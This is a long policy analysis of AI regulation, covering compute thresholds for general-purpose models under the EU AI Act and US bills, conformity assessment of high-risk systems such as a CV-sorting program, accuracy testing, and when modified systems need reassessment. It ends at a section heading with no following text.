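### Distilled and cheaper models

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers should leave the compute used to train the large model out of the small model's total. They must count the compute used to generate private training data with the large model, but this amount is modest.

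If a company trains a model with 30 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens, training takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations. If the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example generated 1 trillion of those tokens, at about two operations per parameter for each token, that adds 8 × 10^23. The total is 2.6 × 10^24, about a quarter of the European threshold, even if the small model has learned much of what the large one can do. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, warned that distillation, fine-tuning and specialised small models might quickly make compute a poor proxy for risk.

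Training methods also improve, so a given capability takes less compute each year. Meanwhile, developers keep spending more. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, the largest training runs grow tenfold in about a year and a half, and a threshold that initially covered only the leading models soon covers many ordinary ones.

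The study forecast how many models would exceed 10^25 operations for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and its confidence intervals together spanned 25 to 2,007 models. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), so even the lower part of that range would be a lot of work for it.

These two trends justify opposite changes to the threshold. A regulator that wants to examine the first models to reach a new level of capability should raise it as the leading models use more computing power. One that wants to examine every model with a particular dangerous capability should lower it as that capability takes less computing power to achieve. Erben and colleagues favour the first aim. They recommended raising the European threshold to 10^26 and concentrating on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

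Their case rests partly on the regulator's limited capacity and partly on the idea that society adapts, for instance by using AI to defend against risks that earlier models created. The idea of adaptation seems plausible for software vulnerabilities, which companies can patch, but is less convincing for biological weapons, where defences may take years to build.

### Open weights, foreign developers and internal use

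An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, so anyone can download and modify it. If the developer is small, the American revenue and spending tests exempt it from the heavier duties, even when its model is as capable as a large company's. Users can spread copies of the model, and an order against the developer would not recall them. The AI Act has no size test for systemic risk, and its exemptions for open-source models don't cover models above the threshold.

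Foreign developers aren't exempt either. The AI Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, including by download, and the federal bill covers entities operating in "interstate or foreign commerce". Checking what a foreign company reports is harder. Erben and colleagues suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, and protecting whistleblowers. They doubt that regulators could verify training compute comprehensively without new laws or international agreements.

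Compute thresholds work better than thresholds based on users or sales for models that a company keeps to itself, because the latter would miss a model that only its developer's staff use, however capable it was. In Illinois and under the federal bill, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training, whether or not it ever releases the model. Illinois also requires large frontier developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to send summaries of their assessments to the state, by default every three months.

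The AI Act is weaker here because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Providers may have to notify the Commission before training ends, but a company could still argue that a model doing its internal AI research is outside the rules.

### Capability thresholds

The alternative is a capability threshold, which would cover models that can do dangerous things, however little compute was used to train them. A capable distilled model would then be subject to the same requirements as the large model it was distilled from. Anthropic suggests that such a threshold may make sense in future, as the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls.

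Under a capability threshold, someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law requires testing. If every developer must test every model, the threshold saves little work. If only developers who suspect a dangerous capability must test, they can avoid the duty by not looking, much as a Canadian department can lower its score by not investigating a possible harm. Tests before release may also miss some capabilities. According to the AI Act's recital on systemic risk, a model's full range of capabilities may become clearer only once it is on the market.

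The AI Act partly addresses this problem by using compute to decide which providers have to argue about capability. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that it will. In that notification, the provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It could support this with actual or forecast benchmark results showing that the model is well behind the most capable models. The Commission doesn't accept a model's safeguards as grounds for an exemption, and the provider's duties apply while the Commission considers the case.

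A panel of scientific experts can alert the Commission to a model below the threshold, and the Commission may then designate it. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. Designation could cover a dangerous distilled model, but only after someone has noticed what the model can do.

The Act's measure of capability is also relative. "High-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects the required level to rise over time. A model that could help someone make a weapon in 2026 might no longer qualify in 2028 because newer models had overtaken it, even though it would be just as helpful.

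The Illinois law considers capability only after a company qualifies as a large frontier developer based on compute and revenue. The company must then define the capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk and assess its models for them. The FRONTIER Act has a similar duty. This avoids the circularity because the law has already determined who must test, but it lets developers set their own capability thresholds, though the federal bill imposes minimum requirements. It also does nothing about dangerous models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A short screening test for models well below that threshold would probably be a better compromise, provided it was cheap enough to run on the many harmless models it would cover.

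### Who can change a threshold

In the EU, the Commission can raise or lower the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, which doesn't require reopening the AI Act. The Commission has been under pressure to raise the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on their own companies. The technology lobby group CCIA complained to Euronews (2025) that the Commission's proposed amendments to the Act had left an "outdated compute threshold" in place.

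The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the compute threshold but not work on the systemic-risk criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). This is unfortunate, because better criteria would help the Commission find dangerous models that a higher threshold would miss. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update in April, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months. The Act's text still had the original figure in late July.

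Illinois gives its emergency management agency less power. From 2029 the agency must include any recommended changes to the law in a yearly report, but only the legislature can change the law. Anthropic wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year. Erben and colleagues recommend reviews twice a year, and also discuss a threshold that moves automatically, such as a tenth of the largest known training run. An automatic threshold would keep up with spending, but companies couldn't easily plan around it, and a leading laboratory could influence it by choosing when to disclose a large run.

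Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years. If training compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year, the largest runs would use 16 to 25 times as much compute after two years. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, and any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication.

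This one-way power conflicts with the bill's own criteria. The US House of Representatives text requires the Under Secretary to set thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware. If those advances made it possible to train a dangerous model with 10^25 operations, the Under Secretary would need to lower the threshold to meet the criteria but would have no power to do so. The states might not be able to cover such a model themselves, because the bill would bar them from imposing new transparency or audit duties on developers for catastrophic risk.

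Letting the Under Secretary lower the thresholds as well as raise them, perhaps with a longer delay for reductions, would fit the bill's stated purpose better. Allowing only increases protects small companies from an agency that wants to extend its own reach, but the 180-day delay already gives companies some warning. Congress could still lower the thresholds by passing another law, but it is slow.

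## How the European Union's conformity assessment works

The AI Act requires the maker of the CV sorter to assess its own program before selling it, as it does for most other uses in Annex III. Outside assessors mainly review biometric systems and regulated products.

The duty hasn't started yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

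A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date can keep selling the same design without any assessment until it makes a significant change to that design. The software company therefore has a reason to launch its CV sorter before December 2027, although few companies can leave a program unchanged for long.

### The requirements

In Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, Articles 8 to 15 contain the requirements for the system itself. Under Article 8, compliance depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. For example, a program that is accurate enough to suggest extra candidates for interview may not be accurate enough to reject people automatically.

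| Article | What the provider must do | Example for the CV sorter |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, and reduce them until the remainder is acceptable | Recruiters may treat a low rank as a rejection |
| 10, data | Use relevant, sufficiently representative data, with as few errors and gaps as possible, and look for bias | Records from one country's employers may not suit another's |
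| 11, technical documentation | Write a file that demonstrates compliance, and keep it up to date | Describe the hiring records, the model and the test results |
| 12, record-keeping | Build in automatic logs | Record when the program ranked each batch of CVs |
| 13, information for deployers | Explain the system's purpose, accuracy and known limits | Warn that the program reads scanned CVs poorly |
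| 14, human oversight | Enable people to understand, override and stop the system | Let a recruiter move an applicant up the list |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Achieve an appropriate level of each | Resist applicants who hide keywords in their CVs |

Risk management continues for as long as the system is in use. The provider removes the risks it can by changing the design, adds controls for others, and informs or trains the deployer about the rest. It has to deal only with risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce. Before sale, it must test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance. The provider chooses these thresholds itself, but it must do so before testing, which prevents it from fitting them to the results.

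Testing for bias often requires data that EU law protects strictly. The software company can't compare rankings across ethnic groups unless it knows applicants' ethnicity. Article 4a, which replaced a narrower rule in 2026, lets a provider process such data if it can't detect and correct bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. The provider must not let other parties access the data, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias.

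Article 17 also requires a quality management system, which covers the company's working methods. The provider needs written procedures for thirteen matters, such as design, testing, data management, incident reporting and the responsibilities of managers and staff. How extensive they must be depends on the company's size. A provider that doesn't fully apply harmonised standards must also write down how else it will meet the requirements.

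Small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger ones, can use a simplified form for the technical documentation. Every provider must keep its documentation available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market, and must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. The Act doesn't require the provider to publish the documentation.

### Who carries out the assessment

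Under internal control, set out in Annex VI, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17 and examines the technical documentation to decide whether the AI system meets the requirements. It also confirms that its development process and its plan for monitoring the AI system after sale match that documentation.

Under Annex VII, a notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It can examine the training and test data, demand further tests, and run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the model, including its parameters. If the training data cause the system to fail, the provider must retrain it before applying again. A successful provider receives a certificate, valid for at most four years for an Annex III system, and the notified body periodically audits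 the quality management system.

Article 43 determines which procedure applies:

| System | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics | Internal control, even if no harmonised standards exist |
| Biometric system whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or, where applicable, common specifications | The provider chooses between internal control and a notified body |
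| Biometric system with no standards or common specifications available, or whose provider has not applied them fully | Notified body |
| Biometric system for which the Commission has restricted part of a standard | Notified body for the restricted part |
| AI in a product under the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as a medical device | The product law's own procedure, with the AI requirements added |
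| System that is both in such a product and on the Annex III list | The product law's own procedure |

Common specifications are rules the Commission can write itself if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss their deadline or deliver inadequate standards. The biometric group covers remote identification, categorising people by bodily features, and emotion recognition. It is the only group in Annex III for which the Act currently gives notified bodies a role.

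Some biometric systems go to a public authority instead of a private assessor. If police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use the system, the notified body is the market surveillance authority, which normally checks products already on sale. The Commission assesses systems that need third-party assessment and fall under its AI Office, mainly those built on a general-purpose model developed by the same company or group as the system.

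### AI inside regulated products

AI in a regulated product is high-risk only if the product's own law requires a third-party assessment. Even so, not all such AI has to go to a notified body, because some product laws offer manufacturers a choice. EU toy safety law, for example, lets a manufacturer assess its own toy if it has followed harmonised standards for every relevant safety requirement. According to the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union, the manufacturer still has that choice when the toy contains a high-risk AI system.

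To have this choice, the manufacturer must also have applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, and no complete set exists yet. If that were still true in August 2028, the toy maker would need a notified body because of the AI component. But Article 43 as amended also provides that an AI safety component alone is no reason to require one. The two provisions are compatible in practice only if the standards are ready in time.

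If a notified body assesses the product, it examines the AI requirements in the same procedure. The 2026 amendment extended that examination to the provider's quality management system. The manufacturer can combine the paperwork for the product law and the AI Act in a single file. By August 2027, the Commission must identify cases where a product law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, so that manufacturers can skip the duplicate requirement.

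Products in Section B of Annex I, such as aircraft, stay outside the AI Act's assessment procedure. The amendment moved machinery into this group. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to the machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until it does, it is unclear whether an AI safety system in an industrial robot will face the same scrutiny as one in a lift.

### Declaration, marking and registration

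Once the system passes the assessment, the provider draws up the EU declaration of conformity and in doing so takes responsibility for compliance. If several EU laws require a declaration for the product, a single one covers them all. Breaking the high-risk rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the provider has some reason to make sure the declaration is accurate even when no outsider has examined the system.

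Software can carry a digital CE marking, which users must be able to reach easily through the interface or a machine-readable code. If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number follows the marking, so a buyer who finds no number can infer that the provider assessed the system itself.

The provider of an Annex III system then registers itself and the system in the EU database. Public authorities also register their use of such a system, but private deployers like the supermarket chain don't have to. The public can't see entries for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead.

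### Using a system before its assessment

Article 46 lets a market surveillance authority admit a specific system to its own country's market for a limited period while the assessment is still under way. The authority can do this only for exceptional reasons of public security or the protection of life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets.

The authority may grant the exception only after concluding that the system meets Articles 8 to 15, so the exception waives the assessment procedure but, at least on paper, not the requirements. To reach that conclusion reliably in a few days, the authority would still have to do much of the assessment.

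In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system and request permission during or after its use. Suppose police use unassessed face recognition software to search recorded video for a kidnapped child. If the authority later refuses permission, the police must stop using the software immediately and discard all the results, but officers may already have acted on a match.

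The authority must tell the Commission and the other member states about each permission, leaving out sensitive operational data. They have 15 days to object, and the Commission can have an unjustified permission withdrawn. For AI in regulated products, only the exceptions in the law governing that product apply.

### Harmonised standards

Articles 8 to 15 are worded very generally, though a provider could try to meet them from the wording alone. CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, are writing standards with more detailed instructions at the Commission's request. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard gets the presumption of conformity only after this citation, and only for the requirements the standard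 covers.

Work on the standards is late. A European Commission timeline shows that the original deadline of April 2025 later moved to August 2026. To save time, the standards bodies decided that a draft could skip its final vote after a positive public enquiry, the stage at which national members and others comment. When a draft skips the vote, they deal with the comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A company may therefore have to follow a standard that still has known faults.

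By early December 2026, one standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems, had completed the process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it as the first standard written to support the Act. The Commission's decision to cite it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

Drafts of other standards have reached the enquiry stage. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went to members for comment in May. The cybersecurity draft went out on 7 May, and its catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, lists 12 January 2027 as the publication date. The Commission would still have to review both after they are published.

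The finished standard helps a company organise its work, but a company that follows it can still sell a program that ranks applicants badly. Its legal effect is also limited, because Article 40 attaches the presumption of conformity for high-risk systems to Articles 8 to 15, while the duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17. For now, a provider that follows the standard still has to show by other means that its data, accuracy and human oversight are good enough. A provider of biometric systems that wanted an assessment today would need a notified body.

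### Turning "accuracy" into a test

Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no number. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) identifies four decisions the provider must therefore make: which metrics to use, how to balance them, which data to test on, and what score is good enough.

One example is an app that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, with an advertised accuracy of 99.8%. Suppose 20 of 10,000 moles are malignant. A program that calls every mole harmless is right 9,980 times, so it is 99.8% accurate but finds no cancers. Another program finds 18 of the 20 cancers but raises 400 false alarms.

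| Measure | Calls every mole harmless | Finds 18 cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of all answers that are correct) | 99.8% | 96.0% |
| Recall (share of cancers found) | 0% | 90% |
| Precision (share of alarms that are cancers) | No alarms | 4.3% |

Judged by accuracy alone, the useless program wins. The provider could correct this by counting each missed cancer as U times as bad as a false alarm. The useless program misses 20 cancers, and the other misses 2 and raises 400 false alarms, so the second program is better if:

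20U > 2U + 400, which means U > 22.2

Most people would probably set U far above 22 for a deadly cancer, but the figure can't be measured. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also point out that some people object to weighing a patient's death against a health service's efficiency at all.

The choice of test data can hide failures too. A provider that balances its data by sex, and separately by ethnicity, may still include too few Black women to notice that the program fails for them.

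The Act requires the provider to document and justify its measures and to report accuracy for relevant groups. A standard on accuracy and robustness is in preparation, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to cover how to select, measure and document metrics while leaving the hard value judgements to providers. Market surveillance authorities, and eventually courts, would then have to decide whether a provider's judgements were "appropriate".

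The CV sorter is harder to assess than the melanoma software because a biopsy can show whether a mole was malignant, but no comparable test shows who would have been the best employee. If the software company compares its rankings with recruiters' past decisions, a program that copies the recruiters' prejudices will score well.

In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) tried to fill the gap between the Act and practical tests. They divided the Act's demands into eleven requirements and matched these with 66 verification methods. Only 13 of the methods test how a system behaves or performs. The others are controls, such as checking that a company keeps versioned records or has assigned responsibilities. The researchers applied the mapping to software that detects cyberattacks inside Scania vehicles.

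For "accuracy and uncertainty", the mapping lists one test, model calibration, which checks whether a model's confidence matches its performance, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. This is useful but reveals little about accuracy. A program that assigned every mole a 0.2% chance of being malignant would be perfectly calibrated on the 10,000 moles above, but it would not help find the 20 cancers. Elsewhere the mapping calls for evidence of performance, again without a pass mark. Buscemi and colleagues don't present the mapping as exhaustive, and a provider could add its own measures, but the provider would then again have to make the four decisions itself.

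### A trial on emotion recognition software

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) carried out a voluntary self-assessment of the software behind RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes according to the emotions a webcam detects on a viewer's face. They then repaired the software and assessed it again. They used a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, and examined two of its six subjects, reliability and fairness. They did not have time to examine others that also carried medium risk.

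Nobody maintained the original software any longer, so the team rebuilt it. The model sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise, and was right 54% of the time, about twice as often as random guessing. Its confidence told a different story. On average the model gave its answer a probability of only about 27%. The team also measured entropy, which shows how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers:

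H = −Σ p ln p

With four equally likely answers, the entropy H is ln 4, or about 1.386. The model's entropy was 1.38, so it gave its own answer only slightly more probability than each of the other three. The original documentation's accuracy figures did not show this.

The training images also lacked information on sex, age or ethnicity, so the team could not check for fairness. The team estimated these characteristics with other software, added a third collection of images, and replaced the model of about 1,700 parameters with one of more than 300,000.

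| Measure | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Average confidence | About 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |

The team measured the two accuracy figures on different sets of images, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The new model was right for 69.8% of women and 66.2% of men. It was right for nearly 70% of white people, 67% of Asian people and 62% of African-American people.

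The new model passed because it exceeded the minimum accuracy of 60% and the team judged the gaps between groups acceptable. But it was right only 45.6% of the time for people aged 70 and over. The team couldn't find more training images of older people and reasoned that older people weren't the installation's main audience, though it acknowledged that the fault would need fixing before the model could be certified for other uses.

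The new model may also be overconfident. If both figures come from the same images, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by about ten percentage points. The team counted the rise in confidence as an improvement, but a calibration test like the one in the mapping would probably have given them reason to question that.

The result falls well short of legal conformity, as Autischer and colleagues acknowledge. The Fraunhofer catalogue isn't a harmonised standard, so following it creates no presumption of conformity. A provider would also need a quality management system, full technical documentation, a plan for monitoring after sale and a formal assessment ending in a declaration. Because emotion recognition is in the biometric group, the provider couldn't certify the system itself while harmonised standards are missing. The Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools since February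 2025, except for medical or safety purposes.

### Should providers assess themselves?

The trial offers some support for self-assessment. The people who found the faults could also change the model, and they wrote much of the documentation as they worked. An outside assessor brought in at the end might have seen an acceptable accuracy figure and never asked about confidence. Self-assessment also means providers don't have to wait for notified bodies, which are scarce, and the declaration makes clear who is responsible if the system does not comply.

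Supporters can add that a notified body has no better definition of "appropriate" accuracy than the provider, because the law doesn't set a pass mark. The CV sorter's provider might therefore pay an outside assessor for an opinion no more objective than its own.

I find this argument less convincing than it first appears, since vague criteria make the assessor's interests more important.

A company that chooses the measure, the test data and the pass mark can usually find a combination that its product satisfies, without falsifying anything. The emotion recognition team had no product to sell, yet it still accepted a model that failed older people. An outside assessor with a reason to be sceptical could at least have asked the team to justify that decision.

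Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that outsiders with limited access and resources find it especially difficult to judge a provider's choice of metrics. Annex VII gives a notified body access to the data and, if necessary, the model, but an applicant rejected by an AI system has access to neither. Under internal control, an authority might not open the file until someone complains. The EU's data protection authorities had wanted third parties to assess high-risk systems from the start.

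The Act's treatment of missing standards is also hard to defend. In 1985 the Council wanted an independent attestation where no standard existed, and the Act follows that principle for biometric systems. But the provider of a hiring program can do its own assessment whether or not a standard exists, even though a bad ranking can keep someone from getting a job. Applying the biometric rule to hiring and similar uses would give providers a reason to adopt the standards and would require an outside assessor only where they didn't.

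The Commission could make this change by delegated act, without new legislation. Article 43 requires it to consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Evidence on how well internal control works will be scarce until providers have used the procedure for a while after December 2027. Authorities could collect this evidence by requesting the technical documentation for a random sample of registered systems and repeating some of the providers' tests.

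## When a changed system must be assessed again

A CV-sorting program that passes its assessment in January may rank applicants differently by March, under the same name and with the same CE marking. Its provider may have retrained it, connected it to new data, or rewritten its prompt (the instructions a language model receives with every CV). If the program runs on another company's model, that company may have released a new version. The program can also get worse without these changes if applicants start writing their CVs differently.

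Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, gives the example of software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease brings in older patients who differ from those in the training data. The provider retrains the model nightly for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation. The hospital's engineers make further changes through an API, an interface that lets other programs work with the software. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists the system is still the same. Many clinicians disagree and want a full reassessment.

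### The legal test

The AI Act settles such disputes with the concept of substantial modification. Under Article 3(23) in Osborne Clarke's text, a change after sale is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new conformity assessment, even if only its current deployer will keep using it.

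Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, applies this to a retailer whose software ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. The HR department starts using it to evaluate employees for promotion, feeds it attendance data and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Together these changes are probably substantial. It is harder to say whether the change would be substantial if the retailer used the software for all its vacancies, or adjusted the scoring weights and shortlist cut-off through the vendor's settings page. The new settings could shift the risks without altering any code or training data.

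The word "affects" in the definition doesn't require compliance to get worse, so a literal reading could include a change that makes the program more accurate. The Act's Recital 128 is broader still, covering any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. The Blue Guide, the Commission's general guidance on product law, is narrower. As Schnurr explains, its test is whether the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased. This seems the better reading, since the literal one would give providers a reason to leave known faults unfixed. But a provider can't tell whether the risk has increased without testing the new version, so it has to do some of the work of an assessment before it knows whether it needs one.

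In a new assessment, the Blue Guide lets a manufacturer reuse tests and documents for anything the change doesn't affect.

### Changes planned in advance

A provider can avoid reassessment by describing future changes in the first assessment. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn after sale don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation.

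The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical software, called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will carry out and test each one, and how they could affect the device's benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If it authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without another application. Any other significant change still needs a new application under the usual rules.

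The important difference is that, under internal control, nobody outside the company has to approve a European provider's list of future changes, so the provider sets the limits of its own exemption. Schnurr calls the breadth of the first assessment a strategic choice. A provider could write that it "may retrain or replace the model to improve performance", which would cover almost any change. The Act doesn't define how specific a plan must be, though the word "pre-determined" suggests that it must be more specific than that. Ferrario doubts that any provider could anticipate every permissible change, especially for generative AI.

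### Expiry, monitoring and incidents

A notified body's certificate lasts up to four years for Annex III systems and up to five for AI in regulated products. The provider can have it extended only after a reassessment. The notified body can suspend, restrict or withdraw it early if the system no longer meets the requirements and the provider doesn't correct the problem in time.

Internal control produces no certificate, so the assessment has no expiry date. If the provider never substantially modifies the CV sorter, it could stay on sale for fifteen years with only its first assessment. During that time the main safeguard is post-market monitoring. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and to check that it still complies. The Commission was supposed to issue a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026.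 Under the amended Act, the Commission is instead to issue guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin for Annex III systems.

The provider must report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They also include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by the CV sorter could qualify. The provider must normally report within 15 days of learning of the incident, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or is a widespread infringement. The Commission has issued draft guidance and a reporting template, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

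The provider must then investigate and correct the fault. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

Neither a bad monitoring result nor an incident automatically leads to a new assessment. A substantial modification requires a change to the system, and in the hospital example the patients changed before the system did. A provider whose system no longer complies must correct it, and the correction may be a substantial modification. This is awkward because a provider that repairs a biased program may face a new assessment, while one that hasn't noticed the bias does not. A fixed expiry date for self-assessed systems would reduce this difference.

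### When a deployer becomes the provider

Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to any company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the hospital engineers' changes were substantial, the hospital would become the provider of its version, while the vendor would remain responsible for the copies at other hospitals.

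The original provider must help the new one by supplying technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. It can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Schnurr points out that the Act doesn't appear to require the company making the change to notify the original provider. A provider with thousands of customers may therefore not know which of them have taken over its duties.

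### Is it still the same system?

Philosophers have long asked whether a ship remains the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank. If identity depended on the parts, each retraining would create a new AI system. Ferrario adapts a theory by the philosophers Carrara and Vermaas that relies instead on what an object is for and the setting in which people use it. On this account, an AI system remains the same between two times if three things stay the same:

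F₁ = F₂, P₁ = P₂ and L₁ = L₂

F is the system's technical function, such as sorting patients. P is its trustworthiness profile, the requirements it must satisfy to work properly in its setting, including accuracy, fairness and explainability. L is its trustworthiness level, an overall measure of how well it satisfies those requirements. In the hospital example, the fairness constraints and new explanations altered P, so the clinicians were right that they had a different system, unless the provider had planned for these changes.

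The AI Act's intended purpose and high-risk requirements roughly correspond to F and P, but the Act has no overall measure like L. Ferrario proposes one with a few broad levels, so that small fluctuations don't matter but a fall from "high" to "medium" prompts the provider to consider reassessment. This would be more predictable than arguing about each metric, but a combined score can hide a serious fault. Suppose the CV sorter scores 80 for accuracy and 90 for fairness, and its combined score is the average, 85. If retraining reverses the two figures, the average is still 85, although the program now treats some applicants worse. The Act's requirements apply separately, so better accuracy can't make up for lost fairness. A combined level would fit the law only if it also set a minimum for each component.

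Ferrario also asks when two systems in use at the same time count as the same system, and finds no test in the Act for standalone high-risk systems. If an authority finds a fault in the CV sorter, it needs to know whether the finding applies to a version that another company sells under a different name.

### Changes to general-purpose models

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a model provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator of such a change is the one-third compute threshold described earlier. If the original model was trained on 42 trillion tokens, as in the earlier example, another company would have to train it on more than 14 trillion further tokens to become a provider, and few companies that adapt a model will come close to that.

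The compute rule applies only to duties for models. A retailer that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand CVs stays far below the threshold, but it may still become the provider of a high-risk hiring system.

California's frontier law requires a developer to publish a new transparency report before or when it deploys a substantially modified version of a frontier model. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", so the developer is the first to decide whether a change qualifies. The developer doesn't need anyone's approval to release the model.

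| Rule | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new intended purpose | New conformity assessment |
| Commission guidelines, general-purpose models | Another company adds more than a third of the original training compute | That company takes on a model provider's duties |
| California, frontier models | The developer deploys a substantially modified version | New public report |
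| FDA, medical software with an authorised plan | A significant change outside the plan | New application to the FDA |

The compute rule is the easiest to apply and the least connected to harm. The FDA's approach probably offers the best balance for high-risk systems, because an outsider examines the limits once and the manufacturer can then work freely within them. But it requires a regulator or notified body with enough staff to examine each plan.

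### Retraining on new data

Suppose the CV sorter's provider plans to retrain it every six months on recent applications. The plan allows a release only if accuracy is at least 80% and the gap between the shares of men and women on the shortlist is at most 5 percentage points. A new version with 83% accuracy and a 4-point gap is a planned change and needs no new assessment. If the gap is 7 points, the version falls outside the plan, and the provider should withhold or reassess it.

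The limits should be measured against the version that passed the assessment. If the plan only required each version to be no more than one point worse than the last, the gap could grow by ten points in five years without breaching the plan. Schnurr suggests periodically checking whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification, but warns about the extra burden. He also wants routine updates to generally stay outside the regime. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input to the series in which his paper appeared.) The periodic check seems worth the extra burden, since a provider that keeps its original tests can run them again.

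The law is less clear when one system's output feeds another. In another example from Schnurr, a hospital program estimates patients' risk before surgery, and a second program uses the estimate to set its alarms after surgery. The first program's provider recalibrates it under an approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. Some patients' estimates change, so the second program may now miss a patient who is getting worse, even though it hasn't been modified. Monitoring must cover interactions with other AI systems "where relevant", but the Act doesn't specify who must retest the combination.

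### Replacing the underlying model

Suppose the CV sorter sends each CV through an API to another company's language model, and the provider switches to a newer version. The change may affect accuracy, bias and robustness. Unless the first assessment covered the planned replacement and specified tests for it, the provider would be wise to treat the change as substantial. Better benchmark results for the new model wouldn't show that the change is minor, because they reveal little about how the model ranks these applicants.

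The supplier might also update the model without changing its name in the API. The CV sorter would then change without its provider doing anything. Read literally, Article 25 could make the supplier the provider of the hiring system, since it covers any third party that substantially modifies one. Legislators probably didn't intend that. The Act requires a written agreement between the two companies on information and technical access, but doesn't specifically mention notice of new versions. A careful provider would insist on such notice and on the right to keep using the old version while it tests the new one.

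A provider might test the new model by sending it one CV in twenty and comparing the results. Schnurr notes that this could count either as research on an unreleased version or as use of a modified system. The Act's exemption for research doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. A separate route for testing high-risk systems would require a plan, registration and the applicants' informed consent.

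### Giving a chatbot the ability to act

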